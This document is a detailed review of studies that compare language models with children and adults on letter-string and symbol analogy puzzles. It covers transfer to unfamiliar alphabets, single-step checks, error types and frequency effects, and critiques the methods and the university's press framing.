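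The symbol problems also cover only two transformations, both order rules, while the letter scores are averages over six, including the sameness rule. Comparing the two averages therefore mixes a change of characters with a change of rules. It is fairer to compare scores within successor problems and within predecessor problems, which the conference paper plots separately. In those comparisons too, people's accuracy did not fall substantially, while the models' accuracy typically did.

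The small number of symbol problems also affects the pooled means. Symbol problems make up 2% of the problems in each model's zero-generalization mean but 14% of the answers in the human mean. Since the models did worst on symbols, raising their share of symbol problems to 14% would have lowered their means and widened the gap with humans.

People were substantially less accurate with symbols than with letters on problems that had one generalization, such as a reversed or a longer string. For the journal version, Lewis and Mitchell wrote 420 of these symbol problems, using seven longer lists of 15 symbols. This comparison is better balanced than the one without generalization, because the symbol and letter problems both use all six transformations.

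The drop complicates the argument from steady human scores. Symbols made the task harder for people once they also had to stretch the rule to fit a different kind of string, even though their scores on the simplest puzzles suggest that a symbol list is no harder to work with than the alphabet. People evidently find it difficult to keep an unfamiliar order in mind while working out a more complicated change, but nobody would infer from this that they have no general notion of "next". A model might have a similar difficulty on a simpler puzzle.

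With one generalization, people and GPT-3 scored nearly the same (0.358 and 0.333), but they were tested on different sets of problems. More than a quarter of the human answers were to symbol problems, which GPT-3 did not do because it was no longer available. With two and three generalizations, Lewis and Mitchell left out symbol problems for both people and models, because these would have been too hard and money for human participants was limited.

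On problems with three generalizations, accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to the next, for either models or people. This is weak evidence of transfer, because both already failed most of these problems in the ordinary alphabet. The models solved only one in five or fewer, so their accuracy had little room to fall in a new alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell were more cautious in the journal version of their paper. The conference version concluded that the models "lack the robustness and generality of human analogy-making". The journal version, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), says that they often lack this robustness, and its final title refers to GPT models instead of language models in general. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since all three models came from one company and the pattern was clear only on the easier problems.

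### Explanations that remain open

GPT-3 probably did not apply one reliable rule for "next" to every ordered list. It often failed when the list was new, and with the larger interval it failed in the ordinary alphabet too. The experiments do not show whether GPT-3 lacked such a rule or had one that it could not carry out under these conditions.

Interference from the memorized alphabet is a plausible cause of some errors with shuffled letters, but it cannot be the only one, because the models did even worse with symbols, which have no memorized order. In Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one, so an inability to read the new list does not seem to explain all the errors either. The models had trouble mostly when that step was part of a puzzle.

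Webb and colleagues later defended the explanation that the models have trouble counting. This fits Hodel and West's results for larger intervals better than it fits Lewis and Mitchell's successor problems, where the interval is one. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be literal answers, which accuracy alone does not distinguish from misreadings of the list.

People and models also worked under different conditions. Lewis and Mitchell expected their participants to take 20 to 30 minutes to complete 14 puzzles and two attention checks, or more than a minute for each. The models had to begin their answers immediately after the opening bracket, and the researchers cut them off at the closing bracket.

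## Children, adults and models on Latin, Greek and symbol versions

The experiments on early GPT models compared them with adults, who solve most simple letter-string puzzles and so may be able to handle the added difficulty of a new alphabet without losing points. Children aged seven to nine get many of the puzzles wrong even in the ordinary alphabet, so their scores should drop if a new alphabet makes the task much harder for people. Stevenson and colleagues compared children and adults with newer models than those Lewis and Mitchell had used. They collected the human answers in the summer of 2023, tested models released up to 2024, and published the study in April 2026.

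### Participants and puzzles

The children came from a public Montessori school in the Netherlands that does not use tablets or computers in their age group. They heard the instructions and then solved the puzzles on a tablet. Of the 44 children, 42 finished, and their average age was 8.3. The researchers also recruited 68 adults, with an average age of 24, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They excluded six who had answered too few puzzles, which left 62.

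The main comparison covers Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma-2 27B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The Google model has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and the Meta model has 405 billion.

Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then five in Greek, then five in symbols. The same rules came in the same order each time. The third puzzle, for example, requires moving the last item two places forward:

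| Version | Example | To be changed | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | e f → e h | k l | k n |
| Greek, for people | ε ζ → ε θ | ι κ | ι μ |
| Greek, for models | epsilon zeta → epsilon theta | iota kappa | iota mu |
| Symbol list | `@ % → @ ^` | `# ~` | `# {` |

All five puzzles contain an order rule, and some also require the solver to repeat letters. An answer with the right repetition but the wrong next letter counted as wrong, so the main scores cannot show whether a model kept the sameness rules while losing the order rules. Stevenson and colleagues therefore tested the rules separately.

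Each person saw the same 15 puzzles. For the models, the researchers shifted every character in a puzzle by one to four places, so that a b → a c might become b c → b d. They combined these variants into 55 versions of the test and gave each model all of them, to get about as many results per model as they had from people.

### Accuracy in each alphabet

The table gives the mean share of correct answers:

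| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

In the Latin alphabet, GPT-4o did about as well as adults, and both GPT-4o and Llama clearly outscored the children. Claude and Gemma did not differ significantly from the children. On symbols, all four models scored below the children. Claude kept 68% of its Latin accuracy on symbols, GPT-4o 56%, Llama 34% and Gemma 23%. Llama lost little accuracy in Greek, where it was the best of the four models, but its accuracy on symbols was almost two thirds lower than in Greek.

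Averaged over the three alphabets, GPT-4o and the children both got about 65% right. But the children did about equally well on all three, while GPT-4o did much better than them on the Latin alphabet, which it knew best, and much worse on the symbol alphabet, which it had just been given.

GPT-4o and the children also found the same puzzles hard. These are the shares of correct answers for each puzzle, with the three alphabets pooled:

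| Puzzle in its Latin version | Adults | Children | Claude 3.5 | Gemma-2 27B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b → a c; g h → g i | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| c d → c c e e; m n → m m o o | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| e f → e h; k l → k n | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| d e → d f f; g h → g i i | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
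| c d → b d; m m n n → l l n n | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o scored within seven percentage points of the children on every puzzle. Both did worst on stepping backwards and stepping two places forward. This does not show that they use a similar method, because those steps may be harder whatever the method.

### The statistical test

Stevenson and colleagues used a mixed analysis of variance, a test that handles comparisons both between groups (such as children and adults) and within the same solver (such as Latin and Greek). For each group, the test divides how much the average changes between alphabets by how much individual solvers depart from that pattern. This ratio, called F, is close to 1 when the alphabet makes no difference. It was 0.27 for children and 0.95 for adults, but 29.5 for Claude, 55.0 for GPT-4o, 88.2 for Gemma and 135.0 for Llama.

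Follow-up tests compared the alphabets in pairs, using a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. Every model did significantly worse in Greek than in Latin, and significantly worse on symbols than in Greek. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses before analysing the data. In the first version of the study, they wrote that they expected people to do equally well in all three alphabets, and that they suspected the models would do worse in unfamiliar ones but had no clear evidence for a prediction about the models.

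The children's scores did not change significantly, but a small sample can miss a real fall. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough check. The children gained 5 points from Latin to symbols, with a 95% margin of about 11 points either way if we cautiously assume that a child's scores in the two alphabets are unrelated. A true fall of more than 6 or 7 points is therefore unlikely, while the smallest fall among the models, Claude's, was 22 points.

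The Greek results are less clear. Claude lost 6 points and Llama lost 5, while the children gained 4. On the same cautious assumption, these differences from the children, 10 and 9 points, are within the margin of error of about 12 points. The evidence that models failed at near transfer when children did not therefore comes mainly from GPT-4o and Gemma, which each lost more than 20 points.

The models' small margins of error can also mislead. Fifty-five runs of one model can't be treated like 55 people, because the runs reuse the same few variants of five puzzles, which make only 20 to 25 distinct puzzles in each alphabet. The runs show fairly precisely how a model does on those puzzles but leave more doubt about how it would do on others.

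### Larger and smaller models

Stevenson and colleagues also tested older or smaller models from the same four companies, including GPT-3 and versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The newest and largest model from each company did best. Size made the most difference on the symbol version, where larger models were markedly more accurate than smaller ones.

This trend is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability. If models of this kind could not apply "next" to a new list at all, larger models should have done little better on symbols than smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge the trend but stress that even the largest models did worse on symbols than on the Latin alphabet.

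The models compared also differ in more than size. GPT-4o and GPT-3 had different training data and were adjusted differently after training, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Only the Llama and Gemma models allow a comparison of sizes within one generation. Size is a poor guide to scores across companies. Llama has 15 times as many parameters as Gemma but scored only 13 points higher on symbols.

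### Differences in procedure

Stevenson and colleagues tried to give the models the same instructions that they had spoken to the children. Several differences remained:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek letters | The characters themselves | Their names, such as alpha and beta |
| Introduction | Two practice puzzles without feedback; adults also had a simple example with feedback | A worked example: if a changes to b, then j changes to k |
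| Name for the new alphabets | "Secret code" letters, for the children | An alphabet or a list |
| Earlier puzzles | Only what the solver remembered | The whole earlier conversation, including the model's own answers |
| Form of the answer | Entered in a browser after private thought | At most ten tokens |

Using the names of Greek letters should have made their order easier for the models, which could recite the alphabet in this form, but it also made answers longer. The answer to the second Greek puzzle is "kappa kappa mu mu", which would not fit within the ten-token limit if each name took three tokens. The limit could therefore have lowered the models' Greek scores for reasons unrelated to analogy. It is less likely to have cut off answers in symbols, which are single characters.

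The worked example probably helped the models. A solver who followed the literal rule "replace the letter with b" would have turned j into b, so the example points towards the answer that people prefer. The children had no such hint but still gave no literal answers, while every model gave some. The example used Latin letters even when the puzzles were in Greek or symbols, so it did not show the models how to use a new list.

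Everyone saw the alphabets in the same order, so people had practised the same rules twice by the time they reached the symbols. If symbols are harder for children but practice helps them, the two effects could cancel out and produce the steady scores in the table. Varying the order between children would have separated these effects. The models had a similar chance to learn because earlier puzzles stayed in the prompt, but their own mistakes stayed there too. In a smaller rerun without the earlier conversation, most scores fell, though Gemma and Llama did better on symbols.

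The ten-token limit came with an instruction, printed in the first version of the study, to give "only" the answer and "no other words or text", so models had to answer at once. This has little effect in the Latin alphabet, because a model has already learned the order. It could matter much more when the model has to look up each symbol, so the limit may have both lowered the scores and widened the gap between alphabets.

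The other differences probably matter less. Calling the symbols a secret code may have motivated the children or suggested to them that the symbols had an order. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always outputs its most probable token. This makes the results repeatable and doesn't obviously favour either side, but a model gets no credit for a right answer that is slightly less probable than a wrong one.

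Some of the researchers' choices favoured the models. Stevenson and colleagues reported results for the best of five wordings of the puzzle and the strongest model from each company. They left models from Mistral and Qwen, which did far worse, out of the main results. A typical 2024 model with a typical prompt would probably have done worse than those in the table. But the models were also banned from writing out steps, and this is the difference most likely to have hurt them in the unfamiliar alphabets.

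### A mismatch in the symbol list

The symbol list printed in the article does not match the answer key. The list is `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`. In the fourth puzzle, `! ^` becomes `! # #`, and the solver has to change `$ {` in the same way. The symbol after `{` in the list is `?`, so the answer should be `$ ? ?`, but the key gives `$ = =`. The fifth puzzle has the same problem in the other direction, and the key to the second contains a closing bracket that is not in the list. All five answers fit a list that ends `{ = : )`.

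The people in the study must have seen a list that matched the answer key. Anyone using the printed list would have missed three of the five puzzles and scored at most 0.40, but adults averaged 0.89. The simplest explanation is a misprint in the article. If the models' prompts contained the printed list, some of their correct answers were marked wrong. The prompts and answers are public, so other researchers can check which list the models saw.

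An error of this kind probably would not account for the whole decline. All four models also did worse on symbols than on Latin letters when the researchers put the symbols in a different order, and Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar decline with their own lists. But such an error could change the size of the decline, and therefore how the models compare with the children.

### An alphabet as an ordered sequence

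Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty with the abstract idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence. People readily apply this idea to a list they have just seen, but the researchers argue that the models do not transfer it flexibly to less familiar material. They add that the models seem unable to build a representation of a new alphabet "on-the-fly", even when given the list, and may need one already stored during training.

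The symbol results fit this account, but the Greek results fit it less well because the models already knew the order of the Greek letters. GPT-4o could recite the Greek alphabet and still lost 22 points, so something other than not knowing the order must have contributed. The model may have known the sequence without being able to use it in an analogy, which would be a failure of transfer, or the longer answers and unusual format may have caused errors. The main experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

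"Unable" is also too strong for the best models. GPT-4o and Claude solved nearly half of the symbol puzzles, all of which require an order rule. There are so many possible strings that random guessing would hardly ever produce a correct one, so the models evidently used the order of the list some of the time, but much less reliably than they used the order of the ordinary alphabet. The researchers softened one description of the symbol results between the first version of the paper and the published one, changing "almost entirely" to "greatly" in describing how much performance deteriorates.

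At the end of the article, they go further. They count the results among the reasons to doubt that these models reason at all, and they agree with earlier psychologists who regard robust analogical transfer as uniquely human. Five puzzles per alphabet cannot support a conclusion that broad. Each puzzle makes up a fifth of an alphabet's score, and the two hardest rules, stepping backwards and stepping two places forward, each appear in only one puzzle. All the puzzles also test the same relation, order in a list. A model could be poor at using new lists but good at transferring other relations, such as cause and effect or part and whole.

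Work from the same research group suggests that the choice of relation matters. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 872 Dutch word analogies that 14,006 children aged seven to twelve had solved on a learning website. The models did as well as the children or better, and some came close to the estimated level of adults. This shows that the children's advantage in the symbol puzzles does not extend to analogies in general. It is not a test of far transfer, however, because word analogies draw on knowledge that models have plenty of.

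### How the university presented the result

The University of Amsterdam announced the study in December 2025, writing that "children easily defeated AI" and using the heading "Children score 67%, AI only 34%". Both percentages cover only the symbol puzzles, and the 34% is the average of the four models' scores. Averaged the same way, the models scored higher than the children on the Latin puzzles (73% to 62%) and slightly lower on the Greek ones (60% to 66%).

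The announcement also said that children did even better in the new alphabet and that the models sometimes dropped below 20%. The children improved by five points, which chance could easily have produced, and of the four models, only Gemma averaged below 20%. The university described the four as among "today's leading AI models", although they dated from 2024 and their makers had since released stronger ones. Stevenson, the lead researcher, said in the announcement that AI models lack the insight that an alphabet is an ordered sequence and mainly recognize patterns in familiar situations. This claim is broader than the article's main finding, which concerns the models that the researchers tested, with the prompts they used.

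Later models may do better on the symbol puzzles, but no one appears to have published a rerun of the three-alphabet test on them. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. *The Riddle Riddle* reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, still tended to respond to how a problem looked instead of what it required. These models were also restricted, because none of them used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering.

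*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around simple abstract concepts. It varied how much reasoning the models could do and asked them for the rules behind their answers. Even the best models often gave rules based on surface shortcuts, and their rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's did. A newer model's high score on the symbol puzzles therefore might not show how it solved them.

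Melanie Mitchell worked on both the shuffled-alphabet experiments and the study with children. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals. A new version of the three-alphabet test would also need new puzzles, because the original ones and their answers are now online and later models may have been trained on them.

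## Tests of single steps and analysis of errors

A model that gets a symbol puzzle wrong may have misread the list, missed the relation in the example or made a mistake writing out the answer. To find out which, researchers have tested models on single steps and classified their wrong answers. Most of the single-step tests are small and had no human participants, but they rule out some explanations that overall accuracy can't.

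### Naming the next or previous item

To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell gave an alphabet in the prompt, asked "What is the next letter after a?" and ended with the start of the answer, "The next letter after a is:". In another version, they asked for the letter before. They asked about every letter or symbol in the shuffled alphabets and in two symbol lists, except those at the ends with no next or previous one.

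The models made no mistakes in the ordinary alphabet and hardly any on pairs of letters that had stayed in their usual places. The table gives their accuracy on pairs that included a moved letter, and on symbols:

| Model | Next, moved letters | Next, symbols | Previous, moved letters | Previous, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.82 | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
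| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 could evidently read a new alphabet when told the starting letter and the direction. If it had looked up letters this reliably inside the puzzles, lookup errors would explain only a minority of its failures. Even at 97% accuracy per lookup, it would get all six lookups right in 83% of the puzzles that need six, yet it solved fewer than half of the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 named the next symbol correctly every time, although symbol puzzles were among the hardest for the models. However, the symbol figures are based on only 18 questions of each kind.

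The 0.75 for GPT-3.5 is a plain average of its scores at four levels of shuffling, which Lewis and Mitchell's conference paper reports separately. When two letters had moved, GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly in 49% of 28 questions. It scored 72% with five letters moved, 92% with ten, and 87% with twenty. GPT-3.5 therefore did worst when the list looked almost normal, perhaps because it then answered from the ordinary alphabet. If it were simply bad at reading unfamiliar lists, it should have done worst on the most heavily shuffled ones. Lewis and Mitchell do not report which wrong letters it gave, and 28 questions is a small sample.

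Hodel and West used a much looser check. They gave GPT-3 whole puzzles in the shuffled alphabet with an interval of one, and counted it as able to process that alphabet if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. A model that had solved 90% of the original puzzles would pass by solving 27% of the new ones. GPT-3 passed on every puzzle type except predecessor, but because the check used complete analogies, we can't determine from it whether a failure came from reading the list or reasoning about it.

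### One or two places away

Stevenson and colleagues ran a similar check on newer models. In their next-previous task, a model gets an ordered list and must name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. There are five questions for each of the four rules. All the models did better at one place than at two, which may explain why they had trouble with the puzzle that moves a letter two places forward.

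The comparison between alphabets came out differently for each model:

- **Claude 3.5** did well, and about equally well, in all three alphabets. Its analogies nevertheless got much worse in symbols.
- **GPT-4o** did well in Latin and Greek, although its analogies were much worse in Greek than in Latin.
- **Llama-3.1 405B** did well in Latin and Greek and badly in symbols, on both the single steps and the analogies.
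- **Gemma-2 27B** was less consistent in Greek than in symbols, whereas its analogies were far worse in symbols.

Llama's errors on the symbol analogies may come largely from misreading the list, because it could not read the list reliably even when the question named the step. That explanation does not work for Claude. Two models can lose accuracy in the same new alphabet for different reasons, and an average over several models combines errors that have different causes.

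Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models seem unable to represent a new alphabet on the fly. They extend this conclusion to this task, but Claude's results here don't fit it. They also note that the models had little trouble naming the previous item, so this check doesn't explain the errors on predecessor puzzles.

### One rule at a time

The same researchers then cut their analogies down so that each contained a single rule. They kept the wording of the original prompts and tested each rule five times. These are the Latin versions:

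| Rule | Example | To be changed | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | c → d | h | i |
| Two places on | c → e | h | j |
| Previous | d → c | h | g |
| Two places back | e → c | h | f |
| Repeat the last letter | c d → c d d | h i | h i i |
| Repeat both letters | c d → c c d d | h i | h h i i |

All four models could solve all six rules in the Latin alphabet. They also solved the two repetition rules without trouble in Greek and in symbols. On the order rules in Greek, Claude did best, followed by GPT-4o. In symbols, every model had trouble with moving two places on and with moving backwards, and "next" was the only order rule that models sometimes applied correctly.

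These models found the repetition in the example and made the same change to characters they had probably never seen in such a puzzle, so the claim that nothing transfers to unfamiliar material is false for them. Their success also makes it unlikely that the symbols or the puzzle's format caused most of the errors on order rules.

This transfer is still limited, because a solver can ignore the list and treat the Latin and symbol versions as the same problem. The models may still lack a general notion of "next", but if the result holds, they did not solve the ordinary puzzles only by recalling similar ones.

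Claude did well on the next-previous task but had trouble with the rule check, although both require the same lookup. Given the symbol list `* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ {`, the next-previous task might ask which symbol comes one before `#`, and the rule check might ask what `#` changes to if `!` changes to `%`. Both answers are `^`, but in the rule check the model must also work out from the example that the relation is "one before". Claude's results therefore suggest that it had more difficulty finding the relation, or connecting it to the lookup, than reading the list.

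Webb and colleagues tested something close to that missing step. They asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in a shuffled alphabet, using intervals from two places back to two places forward, and it answered correctly only 10.8% of the time. They attribute this to poor counting. A model that cannot tell how two letters are related will often miss the rule, even if it can name the letter after any given one. But the test may understate what GPT-4 can do, because a solver might recognize that one letter follows another without being able to say how many places apart they are.

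These results come from few questions. If a model gets five out of five right, its true success rate could still be as low as about 50%. Stevenson and colleagues graph the results of both tasks without printing the numbers, and they gave neither task to children or adults. The difference between repetition and order is convincing mainly because it appears in all four models and agrees with Hodel and West's finding that GPT-3 could still remove repeated letters in a shuffled alphabet.

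Moving backwards is harder for some models even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave two small open models 500 puzzles for each rule, with varying numbers of solved examples. With two examples, both models largely solved successor puzzles such as a b c → a b d, but predecessor puzzles such as b c d → a c d were harder. On these, one of the models, from Google's Gemma family, got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time but always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. So a low score on predecessor puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misunderstood what to do with the rest of the string. Stevenson and colleagues think the difficulty makes sense for systems trained to predict what comes next.

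### Grids with symbols in place of digits

If models can still apply rules about sameness when the characters change, they should be able to do so in other puzzles too. Lewis and Mitchell tested this with digit matrices, grids with one missing entry that Webb and colleagues had invented for their original study. If the rows are 2 5 6, then 5 6 2, then 6 2 and a blank, the answer is 5, because every row contains the same three digits. Other grids repeat one digit along a row or column, or have a third column that contains every digit found in the first two. All of these rules depend on which items are the same.

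Another kind of problem, called progression, depends on numerical order. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Lewis and Mitchell left these problems out of the symbol version. In a separate variant, they kept the digits but put the blank in a randomly chosen cell instead of at the bottom right, where it always was in the original grids.

They gave the problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 301 people recruited online, each of whom solved ten. These are the mean accuracies:

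| Solver | Original digits | Symbols | Digits with the blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.715 | 0.704 | 0.771 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.477 |

The models scored about two points lower with symbols than with digits, and still outscored people. The two averages cover slightly different problems because only the digit version includes progressions, but the models' scores also stayed close when Lewis and Mitchell compared each kind of problem separately. The exception was a small but significant drop on the logic problems, in which one row or column combines the contents of the others.

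This agrees with the rule check. It doesn't show whether the models could have used an order, because Lewis and Mitchell omitted the progressions, the only grids that need one. They could have kept the progressions and supplied an ordered list of symbols, as they did for the letter strings. That would have tested the models' use of "next" in a second kind of puzzle.

Other work finds that arbitrary characters cause models little difficulty when a puzzle doesn't depend on their order. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to match words with strings of symbols. In one puzzle, "horse" goes with `* * * *`, "chicken" with `!!` and "ant" with `!!!!!!`, and the solver has to find the symbols for "human". The answer is `* *`, because the kind of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols gives the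 number of legs. On puzzles of this type, the best model matched people in every condition. In a simpler set about pairs such as square and rectangle, irrelevant extra lines and changes in the order of the examples hurt models' performance more than people's.

Moving the blank cell lowered the models' scores far more than replacing the digits did, although it left the characters, their order and the rules unchanged. Both models' scores fell by about a third of a point out of a possible 1, while people did slightly better than before. To check whether the models understood the new layout, Lewis and Mitchell asked them for the position of the blank in nine versions of a simple grid. GPT-4 found it all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times. Yet the two models scored almost the same on the puzzles with the moved blank, so failing to locate it is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

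A blank in the middle of the grid is plausibly harder because the model has to go back and fill a gap, whereas a blank in the last cell lets it continue the text, which is what language models learn to do. If so, the models' skill at these grids depended partly on having the blank at the end. The result is also evidence that brittleness in these models is not confined to alphabets or to order. Anyone who attributes the models' other failures to trouble reading new lists would need a different explanation for this one.

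### Kinds of error

Stevenson and colleagues sorted all the answers to their three-alphabet test automatically. For a b → a c c with g h, the expected answer is g i i and the literal one is g c c. A one-rule answer applies only part of the change, as in g h h, which has the repetition but not the step to the next letter. The table gives shares of all answers, over the three alphabets together:

| Solver | Correct | Literal | One rule | Wrong rule or copy | Other |
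|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Children | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The remaining 5% of the children's answers were empty. More than a third of GPT-4o's errors were literal answers, which the children never gave. Nearly half of Claude's errors were one-rule answers, which look like failures to carry out or combine two changes. Psychologists see the same kind of error in children when a problem overloads them.

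The models' wrong answers were also closer to the expected answers than the children's were. Stevenson and colleagues counted how many characters had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each wrong answer into the expected one. The models averaged just under two edits in every alphabet, and the children averaged more. In the puzzle c d → b d with m m n n, the expected answer is l l n n. Three children wrote only m m. Six runs of GPT-4o, on this puzzle and its variants, gave answers like l m m n, which moves one m back a step and leaves the other unchanged.

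Lewis and Mitchell read a sample of 184 wrong answers from people and about 160 from each of two models, all on problems without generalization.

| Solver | Another valid rule | A rule that does not fit the example | Related to the string, no clear rule | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 15% | 34% | 13% |
| GPT-3 | 6% | 31% | 55% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 22% | 33% | 43% | 3% |

Here people did choose alternative rules, which made up a larger share of their errors than of the models' errors. This differs from Stevenson's results partly because these are shares of errors, and people made fewer errors. Alternative rules account for roughly 10% of all answers for people and 12% for GPT-4, though the sample was not designed for such an estimate.

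The puzzles also differ, since Lewis and Mitchell's include fixing and sorting a sequence, where alternative rules are easy to find, and Stevenson's do not. In their 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues break down the errors of a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, and 22 of those were on fixing or sorting problems. None of its 14 errors on extension, successor and predecessor problems followed one. In the published version, Webb and colleagues put the overall share at 38%, compared with Lewis and Mitchell's 39% for people, and regard the similarity as a sign that the model errs as people do. The similar totals are weak evidence of this, because people in Lewis and Mitchell's sample found inventive alternatives that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not, and seldom made some of the models' other mistakes, such as adding two letters instead of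 one or reversing the string.

### Literal answers

One of Lewis and Mitchell's examples of a literal answer comes from a fixing problem. The string b f g h i changes to e f g h i, and the solver has to change h i r k l. At least three rules fit:

- Replace the letter that breaks the sequence. In the example that is b, and in the new string it is r, so the answer is h i j k l. The answer key accepts only this one.
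- Replace the first letter with e. This gives e i r k l, the literal answer.
- Move the first letter three places forward, as from b to e. Then h becomes k and the answer is k i r k l.

GPT-4 gave literal answers like e i r k l. People did too, but some also gave answers like k i r k l. Both count as errors, but a solver who writes k i r k l has measured a distance in the alphabet and applied it to another letter, while the literal answer requires no knowledge of the alphabet.

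Whether a literal answer is a failure of transfer depends on how the same solver answers other puzzles. Someone who always replaces the last letter with the one in the example, in both Latin letters and symbols, uses a different rule from most people but transfers it to new material. A model that answers g i in the Latin puzzle and `~ %` in the symbol version has used a different rule in each alphabet. The most likely reason is that it did not identify `@` and `%` as neighbours. In that case, the notion of "next" did not transfer, even though the answer fits the example.

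Stevenson and colleagues pooled the three alphabets in their error table, so it cannot separate these cases, but it does limit how much literal answers could explain. Literal answers made up 13% of all GPT-4o's answers. If all of them were in symbols, they would make up 39% of its symbol answers, enough to account for its whole 37-point fall from Latin. The same extreme assumption would account for all of Gemma's fall, but only about two thirds of Claude's and half of Llama's. For at least those two models, then, a different reading of the puzzle cannot explain the whole fall.

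Models also favour unintended rules in other puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked models for the rules behind abstract grid puzzles. When the grids were in text form, about 30% of the rules that fitted the examples were not the intended ones. Models often relied on local patterns of lines and had trouble recognizing objects. The paper suggests that they may use unintended rules when they lack a strong expectation about what matters. Similarly, a model could give a literal answer in a symbol alphabet because it does not expect the order of the list in its prompt to matter. Counting literal answers separately for each alphabet, and then repeating the puzzles with the intended rule stated, would test that idea.

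## Tests of memorised order, tokenisation and prompt format

The ordinary alphabet appears many times in a language model's training data, so the memorised order may interfere when the model has to use a new one. Tokenisation (how software splits the text) and the wording of the question could also lower its score. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more than others.

### Common text and rare tasks

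Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they get far more practice at continuing a b c than at continuing c b a or x y l. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued that this practice affects models even in tasks where the frequency of a text should be irrelevant. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. For a given input, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

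P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is as a piece of text. If a task has one right answer and a model estimates the fit perfectly, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a model's estimate of fit is never perfect, so some wrong answers keep a little probability, and a common wrong answer can then be more probable than a rare right one.

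In an alphabet where b and u have traded places, the correct way to extend r s t by one letter is r s t b. If a model's reading of the listed alphabet favours b over u by nine to one, but r s t u is twenty times as common in its training text as r s t b, the combined odds are 20 to 9 in favour of u. The model then writes the wrong letter even though it read the list fairly well.

McCoy and colleagues tested their argument with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "how" becomes "ipx". They asked GPT-4 to decode messages written with a shift of 13. It got 51% right when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, although the procedure is the same for both. It sometimes replaced an unusual word with a more likely one, for example decoding "their names were chanted"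 as "their names were changed".

The size of the shift mattered even more. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text, with 13 common because online forums use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. A general procedure for moving letters back 13 places would also work for 12, so GPT-4 had apparently learned particular shifts instead. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it too did better at 13 than at 12. GPT-3's scores similarly fell when Hodel and West raised the interval in the ordinary alphabet.

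Performance also depended on direction. McCoy and colleagues estimated that sorting words into alphabetical order is 150 times as common in web text as sorting them into reverse order, and all five models they tested were better at alphabetical order. This supports the idea that training on forward sequences makes the previous letter harder to supply than the next one.

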